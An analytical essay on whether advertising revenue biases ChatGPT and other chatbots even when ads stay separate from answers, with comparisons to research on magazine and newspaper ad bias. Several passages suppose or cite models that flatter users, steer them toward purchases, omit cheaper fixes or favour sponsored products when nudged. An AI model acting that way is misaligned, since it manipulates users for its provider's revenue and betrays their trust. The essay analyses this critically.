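# Whether advertising revenue erodes a chatbot's neutrality when ads are kept separate from its answers

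## What neutrality means and what separating ads can guarantee

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. Chatbots are expensive to run, and several companies now recover part of the cost by selling ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since launched them in other countries (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Google sells ads around the AI-written summaries in its search results, and Microsoft sells them below the answers of its assistant, Copilot. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' public documentation as of May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) and found that the ads were generally clearly labeled and kept separate from the text the model writes. The companies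 say this design keeps the answers neutral, but critics argue that advertising money can change the answers even when no ads appear in them.

Suppose a student with a free ChatGPT account asks which laptop to buy for under $800. The model describes three laptops and recommends one. Below the reply is a card marked as sponsored, with a computer maker's logo and a link. The reply is the organic answer, which the model generated and whose content no advertiser paid for. The card is an ad unit. Separation means that the company running the chatbot chooses and displays the ad unit apart from the organic answer. OpenAI calls its promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers "answer independence", and it is one of five principles the company has published for its advertising.

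Researchers have also built systems that weave ads into the answers. *GEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Hu, Zhang and colleagues for such systems, includes a question about sights in Seattle. One method listed a few landmarks and then promoted Sydney, with a link to a tourism site. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) contains a prompt that gives the model the advertiser's name and ad text and tells it to blend them into the reply, "not something like appending the ads after just answering the question". That instruction rules out separation, in which the ad is appended after the answer.

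### Two senses of neutrality

An answer has narrow neutrality if it does not depend on which advertisers pay the provider. If a rival replaced the computer maker on the student's card, or if the card were removed, the answer should still list the same three laptops for the same reasons. Broad neutrality is stronger and requires that the provider's interest in revenue not shape the answer, whoever the advertisers are.

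An answer can meet the narrow condition and fail the broad one. Suppose the student's old laptop is only slow, and a cheap memory upgrade would fix it. Suppose also that the provider tried many versions of its model over a year and kept the ones whose users went on to talk about shopping. The resulting model recommends new laptops without asking what is wrong with the old one. No manufacturer paid for that habit, and swapping one advertiser for another would not change the reply, but revenue still shaped it.

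OpenAI has made promises of both kinds. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the narrow one in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, writing that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". The company came close to the broad one in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time spent in ChatGPT benefits users.

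The rule behind that second promise is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave. It forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI", and no later instruction can override the ban. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading. The right reply compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, while the wrong reply urges the upgrade. Because the rule is about the model's goals, it does not obviously cover the laptop model in the example above, which has no goal of earning money but kept a habit because that habit earned money.

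### From training to the ad unit

Seven stages lie between the raw text that a model learns from and the card on the student's screen. Two of them finish long before she types anything. During training on text, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing that includes product reviews and press releases, and it picks up associations between brands and qualities without any payment to the provider. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through ratings and rewards, and the company decides what earns a reward. Separating ads from answers doesn't affect either stage, and OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec.

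The model receives a user's question together with standing instructions that the provider wrote in advance. OpenAI calls its own instructions "system messages" and notes that users may not know about them. If one told the model to favour a partner's products, the user would still see an ad-free answer above a labelled ad card. Models do tend to follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. In ChatGPT, the safeguard against this is a further promise from OpenAI that it will never use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose.

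The model may next retrieve web pages and draw on them. Qiu and Mei point out that a provider could add advertisers' bids to the score that ranks those pages, and the reply would still read as organic. Sellers can also influence this stage without the provider's help. In an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, which Qiu and Mei cite, manipulated web content made a Bing assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. Such tampering falls outside both senses of neutrality because the provider receives no money from it, and it also affects ad-free assistants.

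The model then generates the answer, and separation applies at this stage. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT has no access to the ad on the student's screen unless she chooses to share it. The remaining stages are ad selection and display. The ad system takes the conversation as input, sometimes including the model's replies, ranks the eligible ads by relevance and bid among other factors, and places the winning ad below the answer under its label.

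Within one conversation, information flows only from the answer to the ad. Over millions of conversations, though, the company learns which kinds of exchange bring in money, and it also controls every stage before the ad.

### The answer as a function

The organic answer can be written as *A* = *f*(*q*, *s*), where *q* is the query together with the rest of the conversation, and *s* is everything the provider has fixed beforehand, including the model's trained parameters, its standing instructions and the rules for ranking web pages. The ad unit is *D* = *g*(*q*, *A*, *b*), where *b* is the advertisers' bids. Separation means that neither *b* nor *D* is an input of *f*, so changing *b* while *s* stays fixed doesn't change the answer. This is narrow neutrality, and separation guarantees it as long as nobody writes a commercial preference into *s*.

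But the provider chooses *s*. Suppose it picks the settings that maximize *U*(*s*) + *λR*(*s*), where *U* is the benefit to users, *R* is ad revenue, and *λ* is the weight the provider puts on revenue. Broad neutrality requires *λ* = 0, which the layout of *f* and *g* does not guarantee. Revenue depends on the settings because the ad system matches ads to the conversation and because one answer affects what people ask next. A provider with *λ* above zero can therefore gain by changing the answers. The weight can be implicit in the choice of metric used to decide whether a new version ships. Even narrow neutrality may suffer over the long run, since *R* also depends on *b*, and settings tuned for revenue would come to favor the trades that bid the most.

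Money can thus influence an answer in two ways. In direct influence, an ad or a commercial instruction reaches the model while it writes. In drift, many product and training decisions gradually shift answers toward what earns revenue, without any paid instruction. Separation keeps the ad away from the model, but outsiders still have only the company's word that there are no hidden instructions, and separation does not prevent drift.

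### Four routes of drift

- Engagement optimization starts from the fact that an ad needs a conversation to sit under, so more conversations mean more ads. If the provider chooses between two versions of its model by an A/B test, in which it randomly gives users one version or the other and lets a metric decide, and that metric is an engagement metric such as daily returns, messages sent or time spent, then the version that flatters people or keeps them talking may win.
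- Withheld quality is the temptation to leave the free answer slightly worse than it could be, because a complete answer can spare the user the click on an ad. The provider need not publish anything false; it can simply shelve an improvement.
- Steering toward monetizable queries means moving people to questions beside which an ad can be sold, usually questions close to a purchase. A model that ends its advice on a slow laptop with an offer to compare new ones has done this, whether or not anyone pays for the offer.
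- Advertiser-friendly tuning comes from brand suitability, the requirements that advertisers have about the content near which their ads may appear. A provider could train its model to blunt or avoid awkward subjects so that more conversations meet them.

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, shows the commercial pressures behind these routes. Advertisers can aim a campaign at conversions, meaning purchases and similar actions, and some can use "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads away from conversations that breach their own policies. Both tools affect which ads appear. They give OpenAI a reason to care which conversations people have, but they are not evidence that it has altered an answer.

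### The dispute, and what would settle it

One argument for separating ads is that users can check whether an ad is labeled and sits outside the answer, even though they can't see from the screen what went into the model. Ads woven into the answer are much harder to check. Qiu and Mei cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which 49% of users failed to detect them. Separation also prevents companies from buying a place in the answer. A manufacturer with a large budget can buy the ad card but not a place among the three laptops, and a small rival doesn't need that budget to appear there.

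The provider also has a commercial reason to keep its answers neutral. People ask a chatbot for advice because they trust it, and if they catch it serving the company they may leave, which would shrink the audience for ads. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ad pilot, which suggests that it watches for this damage. But the figure is unaudited and comes from an interested party. It also measures only trust, and people can trust a slanted answer if they haven't noticed the slant.

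The opposing case is strongest on this last point. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, a June 2026 opinion piece for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, dfewer argues that influence can take the form of ranking, framing, omission, defaults and nudges, none of which looks like an ad. On this view, perfect labels would not help, because the developer optimizes for its main source of revenue and keeps quality just high enough that users don't leave in large numbers. Both sides expect the provider to protect whatever users would notice losing, but they disagree about how much users would notice. For example, a student will notice if the recommended laptop breaks in a month, but she will probably never notice that the answer left out the memory upgrade.

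The critics' argument also has weaknesses. It assumes that ads are, or will become, the main source of revenue. *Just Ask for a Table* cites reported ad revenue at an annual rate of roughly $100 million six weeks into the pilot. That is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, though the pilot then covered only the United States. Subscriptions also distort answers, since dfewer grants that a company funded by them will satisfy its users just enough to keep them paying. A flattering or evasive answer from a chatbot with ads is therefore not by itself evidence that the ads are to blame.

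The right evidence for direct influence is fairly clear. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends a product under some intervention, minus the probability without it. If a system recommends a laptop in 30 of 100 answers when the laptop's maker is not advertising and in 45 of 100 when it is, the influence is 15 percentage points. Testers need to repeat each question many times because answers vary even when the advertising doesn't change. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. If recommendations for a product rise when its maker advertises and fall when it stops, by more than this ordinary variation, that would refute the claim that answers are independent of ads. Finding no such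 difference across many products would support the claim.

In the same audit, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. AI Overviews carry ads but had the lowest rate, so a chatbot's tendency to state preferences is not by itself evidence of advertising's influence.

Drift is much harder to detect. Comparing accounts with and without ads won't reveal it if both run on the same settings, because tuning for revenue would shift both sets of answers equally. There is also no untouched model to compare with, and Qiu and Mei list the lack of a sound neutral baseline among the open problems. If a provider's answers moved toward purchases after it began selling ads, while those of similar ad-free assistants did not, that would support the critics. Internal company records would be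 stronger evidence, such as which metrics decided a release, what the raters rewarded, and whether anyone shelved an improvement because it reduced clicks. The best evidence on the other side would be records of OpenAI releasing better answers despite a known loss of ad revenue. dfewer observes that it is not known how OpenAI audits answer independence, or what independent verification would look like. OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but describes the view they give as "low-resolution". Such a test could detect a model that presses the student to buy a subscription, but would probably miss one that never mentions the memory upgrade.

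## ChatGPT's ads: how the separation works and how it has changed

In 2024, well before OpenAI sold any advertising, Sam Altman called ads in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). By December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI staff had discussed at least two designs, one with ads in labelled modules apart from the replies and another with sponsored content in the replies themselves. AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads*, a blog post from a maker of ad-blocking software, repeats an example from those discussions, in which a user asks for mascara recommendations and the response features an ad for the retailer Sephora.

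Altman had stopped all work on advertising on 2 December with an internal "code red" order, according to PPC Land, a trade site about online ads. OpenAI then announced its ad plans on 16 January 2026 and chose the separate module. The mascara example is weak evidence of what OpenAI intends, because companies discuss many things they never build. But it shows that separation was one option among several, and OpenAI could reconsider it.

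### The five principles

OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), written by the executive Fidji Simo, lists five principles. Under "mission alignment", OpenAI says it pursues advertising only to support its mission and make AI more accessible. "Conversation privacy" means that advertisers can't read people's conversations and that OpenAI never sells them user data. "Choice and control" means that users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads, and always have a way to avoid ads altogether. The other two principles, "answer independence" and "long-term value", directly concern neutrality.

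Answer independence combines three statements: ads do not influence the answers, OpenAI optimizes the answers for what is most helpful to the user, and ads are always separate and clearly labeled. The first is a promise of narrow neutrality, while the second amounts to a promise of broad neutrality.

Under "long-term value", OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and user experience above revenue. The first pledge doesn't mention other engagement metrics, such as weekly users, messages sent or how often people come back, so a team could release a new model because it brought more people back each day without breaking the pledge as worded. The promise to put trust above revenue only helps when somebody notices that the two conflict, which may never happen with drift.

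### How an ad reaches the screen

The test that began on 9 February covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans had no ads. OpenAI also excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be. OpenAI chose ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers qualified, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant one first. Advertisers received totals, such as views and clicks, and had no access to chats, memories or personal details.

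Users who turn off personalization still get ads, but the ad system ignores their other chats and their ad history. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which personalization is off at first. The ad system uses the current question, a rough location and the type of device, and OpenAI asks users to choose before it personalizes their ads.

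OpenAI's current guide for advertisers gives a fuller account of the ranking than the February announcement did. OpenAI now describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the standard form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest product wins. Suppose a laptop maker bids $5 per click and scores 0.4 for relevance to the student's question, while a seller of refurbished laptops bids $3 and scores 0.8. The products are 2.0 and 2.4, so the refurbisher wins. It pays only what it needed to match the runner-up, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50. The weighting makes it expensive to show people irrelevant ads, but it doesn't make it impossible, since the laptop maker would have won with any bid above $6. (The guide does not give OpenAI's own formula, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.)

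*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs the ad auctions and serves the ads. This model reads the same conversation as the model that answers the user, so separation requires that it pass nothing to the answering model. OpenAI tells users that the systems are separate, but it doesn't say on its help page whether the two models have a common origin or learn from the same data.

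### When the model can see an ad

Users can share an ad with the model that writes the answers by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. Once the student does this, the ad becomes part of her conversation, or part of *q* in the previous section's notation, and the model can answer questions about it. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence these responses, but that can be true only in a limited sense, because the advertiser wrote the headline and description that are now in the model's input.

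This is a mild exception to the separation, since the student asked for it and knows that the ad is there. But if she has allowed ChatGPT to refer to her chat history, a later answer can draw on the exchange about the ad, perhaps after she has forgotten how it started. OpenAI says that just viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.

ChatGPT is not a reliable source on how its own ads work. When a writer for the trade publication AdExchanger asked it in April, OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong.

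### What has changed since February

The changes that OpenAI has announced since February affect what surrounds the organic answer, what OpenAI earns from a conversation, or both, but none of them alters the answer itself.

The placement rules have become looser. In February OpenAI barred ads from appearing near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The help page now refers only to "sensitive topics", and to "personal health" instead of "health". According to the page, some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria, but political ads remain banned. A general question about vitamins might therefore carry an ad now, although a question about the user's own illness should not. This changes where ads appear, but it also increases the number of subjects on which OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the conversation goes.

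OpenAI also changed what advertisers pay for, which matters more for neutrality than any new format. At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a self-service tool for buying ads (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Its guide now recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At the launch price, OpenAI earned 6 cents per view whether or not the user clicked. At $4 per click, it earns the same average only if 1.5% of the people who see an ad click on it.

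When advertisers paid per view, OpenAI lost no revenue by giving the student a complete answer that left her with nothing to look up, because she had already seen the ad. When they pay per click, the same answer may lose it a paid click. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August most campaigns were paying for clicks or aiming at outcomes such as purchases, which depend on what people do after they read an answer.

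OpenAI defends the change by arguing that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped somebody move forward. Payment per click does give it a reason to stop showing ads that nobody wants. In June, AdExchanger reported from the Cannes advertising festival that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, had said the ad business should be judged by whether ads help people get things done, not by impressions or time spent. But an ad system can't observe helpfulness directly, and the clicks and purchases it can count also rise when an answer leaves people wanting to shop.

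At about the same time, OpenAI began receiving data on purchases. Advertisers can now add a pixel, a piece of code that reports what visitors do, to their websites, or send the same information from their own servers through OpenAI's Conversions API. Advertisers still see only aggregated results, but OpenAI learns that a person who saw an ad went on to buy something, and it already holds the conversation that came before. OpenAI says these signals help it show more relevant ads and build systems that are "accountable to real outcomes". It does not suggest in the announcement that it uses purchase data to train the model that writes the answers, but it does not rule that out. For critics who worry about drift, this is the most important gap in the published account, because the data could show which kinds of answer come before a sale.

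Since the summer, advertisers have also been able to upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and target ads to those people, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. This affects who sees an ad, but it doesn't change ChatGPT's answers.

Two new ad formats change what surrounds ChatGPT's answers more visibly. In one, which OpenAI is testing, users see several images from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates a picture for them. The ad is labelled, stays separate from the picture and disappears when the picture is finished. Nothing suggests that the ad affects the picture. But OpenAI can now sell the time people spend waiting, and a faster image generator would leave less time to show the ad. This gives OpenAI a small incentive to hold back improvements in speed, though there is no sign that it has done so.

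The other format is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI launched in September. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that answers from material the brand has chosen, such as its product list or help pages. The agent's replies are ads and aren't part of the organic answer, so the separation formally holds, but users can tell a card from an answer more easily than they can tell one chat from another. In AI Ad Economy's interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan of OpenAI said that the company wants ads to be "very native", both in how people experience them and in how the system ranks them. A native ad takes on the form of the content around it. Awan may only mean more ads that people can talk to. If he means ads that look more like answers, the visible separation will weaken even if the model never receives bid information.

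OpenAI has also expanded the ads' reach. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’: OpenAI offers ChatGPT ads to new markets* reported that by May, advertisers in the United States could also reach people who were not logged in. The ads were available in over 40 countries by the end of August. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said they were in about 90 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

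The growing number of advertisers makes narrow neutrality easier to keep. A company that depends on a few dozen large advertisers has to worry about offending each of them, while one with 100,000 can lose almost any of them without much harm. But having more advertisers doesn't help broad neutrality, because all 100,000 benefit when users talk about buying things, and OpenAI earns more from them as a result.

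OpenAI has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to sell the ad space it can't fill itself, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The two companies' software lets advertisers place ads on websites and other digital platforms. Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) adds that sales through the two companies are modest so far and that people familiar with the deals expect them to grow. Advertisers use the outside software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, but OpenAI's own system decides where and when each ad appears, so the deals don't give outsiders a way to influence ChatGPT's answers. They do slightly change OpenAI's incentives, because it will earn money from more conversations if outside sellers can fill more of the empty slots. In April a spokesperson said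 that ChatGPT had no target for how often it shows ads and displayed them only when they were relevant.

### OpenAI's evidence that trust has held up

OpenAI has defended the ads with its own measurements at least three times. In March it reported no impact on trust metrics and said that few people dismissed the ads and that their relevance was improving. In June David Dugan, who runs its advertising sales, told an audience at Cannes that the share of people who dismiss an ad had halved since launch. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI also said that ads had not measurably changed how people use the app. At the end of August the company wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

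These claims are hard to evaluate because OpenAI left out almost every number. It hasn't said what the trust metrics are, how many people they cover, or whether it compared users who saw ads with similar users who didn't. It also hasn't said how small a change its measurements could detect, so "no impact" may rule out only a large drop in trust. The fall in dismissals could be from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Dismissals may have fallen because the ads became more relevant, as OpenAI suggests. But people also stop bothering to close ads once they're used to them, and those who disliked the ads most may have paid for a plan without them or accepted the lower limits of the free ad-free option.

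To judge whether the answers are independent, an outsider would need to know, among other things, whether anyone who works on ad revenue has a say in which models OpenAI releases. Even complete figures on dismissal rates and usage would not settle the question, because they show only whether the ads annoy people or drive them away.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that work on model alignment (making a model behave as intended). The second proposal goes beyond OpenAI's principles, which separate ads from answers on the screen and in the software but don't mention the people who work on each or their goals.

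### How much money is at stake

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. It is usually measured by its annualized run rate, which scales revenue from a short period up to a full year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* reports that this rate rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August, about 2.5% of the company's total. In early December, Friar said it had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier and $3 billion on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day after Thanksgiving weekend. According to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, she warned that the $3 billion figure came from a single day and would take a while to become steady. Total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads made up about 4% of it at the $2 billion rate and 6% at the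 Cyber Monday rate.

These shares count against the critics' assumption that ads are the main source of revenue. A company would be foolish to damage a product that brings in $50 billion for the 4% that comes from ads. But companies base product decisions partly on what they expect to earn later, and OpenAI expects a great deal from ads. In April it told investors that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The run rates above imply ad revenue of only about $1 billion for 2026, if it grew steadily between those dates, so OpenAI is probably well short of the first target. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the second target would require about $83 per user a year, compared with $2.50 at $3 billion a year.

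Some of that growth could come from more countries, more advertisers and better matching, none of which requires changing the answers. The rest would have to come from the conversations. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reported that an OpenAI marketing executive said in August that 20% of users show "commercial intent". A company that wanted more revenue from the same audience could try to raise that share, and changing what the chatbot says and suggests could be one way to do so.

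Advertisers' results add to the pressure. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced its first billion, advertising agencies were writing on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads. OpenAI in effect replied with a success story about an online shop whose sales from the ads were three times what it spent on them over 28 days. OpenAI chose this single example, and even this shop made money on the ads only if it kept more than a third of each sale after its other costs. The LinkedIn complaints are also weak evidence, because they don't show how common the problem is. If they are typical, however, advertisers will bid less for each click, and OpenAI will need either more clicks or clicks that more often end in a purchase. So far it has responded with lower prices, better measurement and more precise targeting, none of which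 changes the answers.

OpenAI's finances make it harder for the company to be patient. It will use up about $45 billion in cash this year against expected revenue of about $35 billion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI plans to roll out ads more widely and hopes to list its shares next year, according to the same article.

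On 3 December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly active users as the company's most important business metric, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He said, for example, that if the same spending would bring in more users in one region but more expected future revenue in another, OpenAI should favor the second, all else being equal.

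The memo doesn't mention ChatGPT's answers, and a company can use revenue to decide where to spend its marketing budget without using it to train a model. Brockman also said that safety and security should be part of everything the company does. Still, the memo is hard to reconcile with the January principle of putting user trust and experience above revenue. The commercial argument for neutral answers is that losing users' trust would eventually reduce revenue. Time-discounting gives that future loss less weight, but at a low discount rate it would still count for a lot. However, according to NTV, Brockman told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, and a gradual slant could easily take longer than that to drive users away.

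## Magazines, newspapers and YouTube: advertiser influence on content kept apart from ads

Newspapers and magazines carried ads long before chatbots did. To protect their articles from advertisers' influence, they put ad sales and editorial work in separate departments. Sales staff may not assign, change or kill a story, and editors are supposed to ignore who bought the ads. Readers can see the borders and labels around the ads, but they have to trust the newsroom to follow these rules.

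ChatGPT's separation is stricter in one respect, because the model that writes the student's answer has no access to the ad below it. Magazine editors can find out who advertises by opening the magazine, and under the newsroom rule they must disregard what they know. At OpenAI, the people in the editor's position are those who decide how to train and instruct the model.

Editors have long said that the rule separating editorial content from advertising works. In 1996 *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors at several personal finance publications, all denying that advertisers had any influence on what they published. Researchers have since checked such claims by comparing what publications printed with what advertisers paid them.

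### Mutual fund ads and recommendations

A mutual fund pools many investors' money and charges them a yearly fee. One company, called a fund family, may run dozens of funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, chose funds for their test because fund quality is unusually easy to measure. If a car magazine praises the muscle cars advertised in it, its staff may simply like muscle cars. With funds, past returns and fees are public, so a researcher can compare two that look equally good by those measures.

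Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz studied mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*) and two national newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*). In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent over $1 million on ads in *Money* had at least one fund on its annual list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 7% of the companies that hadn't advertised there. Much of this gap exists because big advertisers run more funds. Of the individual funds run by the big advertisers, 3.0% made the list, compared with 1.3% of those run by companies that hadn't advertised.

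Advertisers' funds might also have been better, so the authors estimated the effect of advertising with other things held equal. In simplified form, their equation was

*mention* = *α* + *γ* × (ads in this publication) + *β* × (other factors) + *ε*

where *mention* is whether the publication recommended the fund that month, *α* is a constant and *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The other factors include the fund's returns, fees, size and independent rating, and what its family spent on advertising everywhere. If editors ignore advertisers, *γ* should be zero. A fund whose family advertises heavily in *Money* should do no better there than a similar fund whose family spends the same amount elsewhere.

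| Publication | Fund ads per year | Share of its ad revenue | Effect of $1 million in ads on a fund's chance of a positive mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiplinger's* | $12.2 million | 28% | up 0.1 points, from 0.08% |
| *SmartMoney* | $8.7 million | 16% | up 0.2 points, from 0.2% |
| *Money* | $22.1 million | 15% | up 0.2 points, from 0.5% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | $48.5 million | 3.8% | none found |
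| *New York Times* | $14.0 million | 1.1% | none found |

In all three magazines the effect was positive and very unlikely to be due to chance. Even a fifth of a percentage point matters, because a family has many funds and a magazine recommends few. The authors estimate that advertising accounted for eight or nine of the 100 places on *Money*'s list and more than a fifth of the positive mentions in the other two magazines.

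### Why the newspapers came out clean

The amount of fund advertising can't explain the difference, because the *Wall Street Journal* took in more of it than any of the magazines. Reuter and Zitzewitz point instead to dependence on that advertising. Losing every fund advertiser would have cost the *Journal* less than 4% of its ad revenue, but *Kiplinger's* more than a quarter. The pattern among the magazines also fits this explanation, with the largest relative effect at *Kiplinger's* and the smallest at *Money*. But there are only three magazines to compare, and $1 million was a much bigger sum to *SmartMoney* than to *Money*.

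If magazines favour advertisers because they depend on advertising revenue, one might expect the bias to grow when money is short. The researchers could test this because fund advertising fell by 67% between 2000 and 2002. The bias at *SmartMoney* was strongest in 2002, but at *Kiplinger's* and *Money* it had peaked during the boom of 1999 and 2000.

The authors also suggest that the newspapers had more reputation to lose, and that journalists who most dislike favouring advertisers may choose to work at such papers. They could not test either idea directly.

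The newspaper columns may also have been a poor place to look for bias. The *Journal* column reported industry news and rarely recommended anything, so a mention there was a smaller favour to an advertiser. The *Times* column profiled one fund a week, which produced only 201 mentions, compared with nearly 1,800 positive ones in *SmartMoney*. A modest bias could go unnoticed in a sample that small. I still think dependence on advertisers is the most likely explanation, but the result covers only these two columns, not the rest of either newspaper.

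### Whether the ads came first

Advertisers may choose outlets that already favour them. A fund family has good reason to advertise in a magazine whose editors like its funds, and the ads would then follow the praise instead of causing it.

Reuter and Zitzewitz tried to rule this out in several ways. They measured advertising over the 12 months before each mention. To check whether ads were a sign of hidden quality, they added the funds' later returns to the equation, which changed the results little. They also predicted each family's ads in one magazine from its ads in the other two, to remove the effect of any special bond between a family and one magazine's readers, and got similar results. Families that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than families that did not. Finally, critical mentions did not rise along with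 the praise, as would be expected if ads had merely made readers curious about a family's funds.

None of this evidence comes from a randomized experiment, as the paper acknowledges. A fund family might start advertising just when it has funds that editors would have liked anyway. But the alternative explanations require several coincidences, so the paper's conclusion that the ads probably caused the recommendations is reasonable.

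The influence may have arisen without anyone ordering reporters to favour advertisers. A former reporter at one of the magazines told the researchers that reporters commonly screened a database for suitable funds, then chose among them partly by which had a senior contact available to quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters. A reporter using this method could therefore favour advertisers without realising it.

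An earlier study by Reuter found something similar at *Wine Spectator*, which says it rates wines in blind tastings. Advertisers' wines scored slightly higher there than expected from their ratings in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no ads. About half the difference was associated with the magazine's choice of which advertisers' wines to taste again, a choice that blind tasting doesn't control.

Readers who followed the biased fund recommendations lost little, because the advertisers' funds later performed about as well as the funds they had displaced. But Reuter and Zitzewitz also found that the magazines gave a lot of weight to past returns and too little to fees. For *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, picking the cheapest funds would have done better. The researchers treated the magazines' approach as a legitimate school of thought, but admitted that it could itself be a form of advertising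 bias, since a magazine that recommends only cheap funds makes ads for expensive ones less effective.

The equation compares advertisers with non-advertisers, so it can detect a magazine that favours its sponsors (a failure of narrow neutrality) but not one whose whole approach suits the fund industry (a failure of broad neutrality). Other things equal, every publication in the study except *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no ads, was more likely to mention funds with higher fees. The two newspapers did this too, so the pattern may have more to do with what makes a lively article than with advertising. Refusing ads did not guarantee good advice either. The US stock funds that *Consumer Reports* recommended did slightly worse than similar funds, although the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

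### Leaving out bad news

Advertisers can also benefit from what a publication leaves out. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. They matched the recalls of the nine largest manufacturers, and more than 13,600 articles about recalls from 115 daily papers, with each manufacturer's monthly ad spending in each paper, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020).

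The more a carmaker had advertised in a newspaper over the previous two years, the less likely the paper was to report that manufacturer's recalls, and the fewer articles it ran when it did. The effect was stronger for recalls that involved more cars or more dangerous defects, the ones readers most need to hear about. It was strongest at small papers that carried ads from local dealers.

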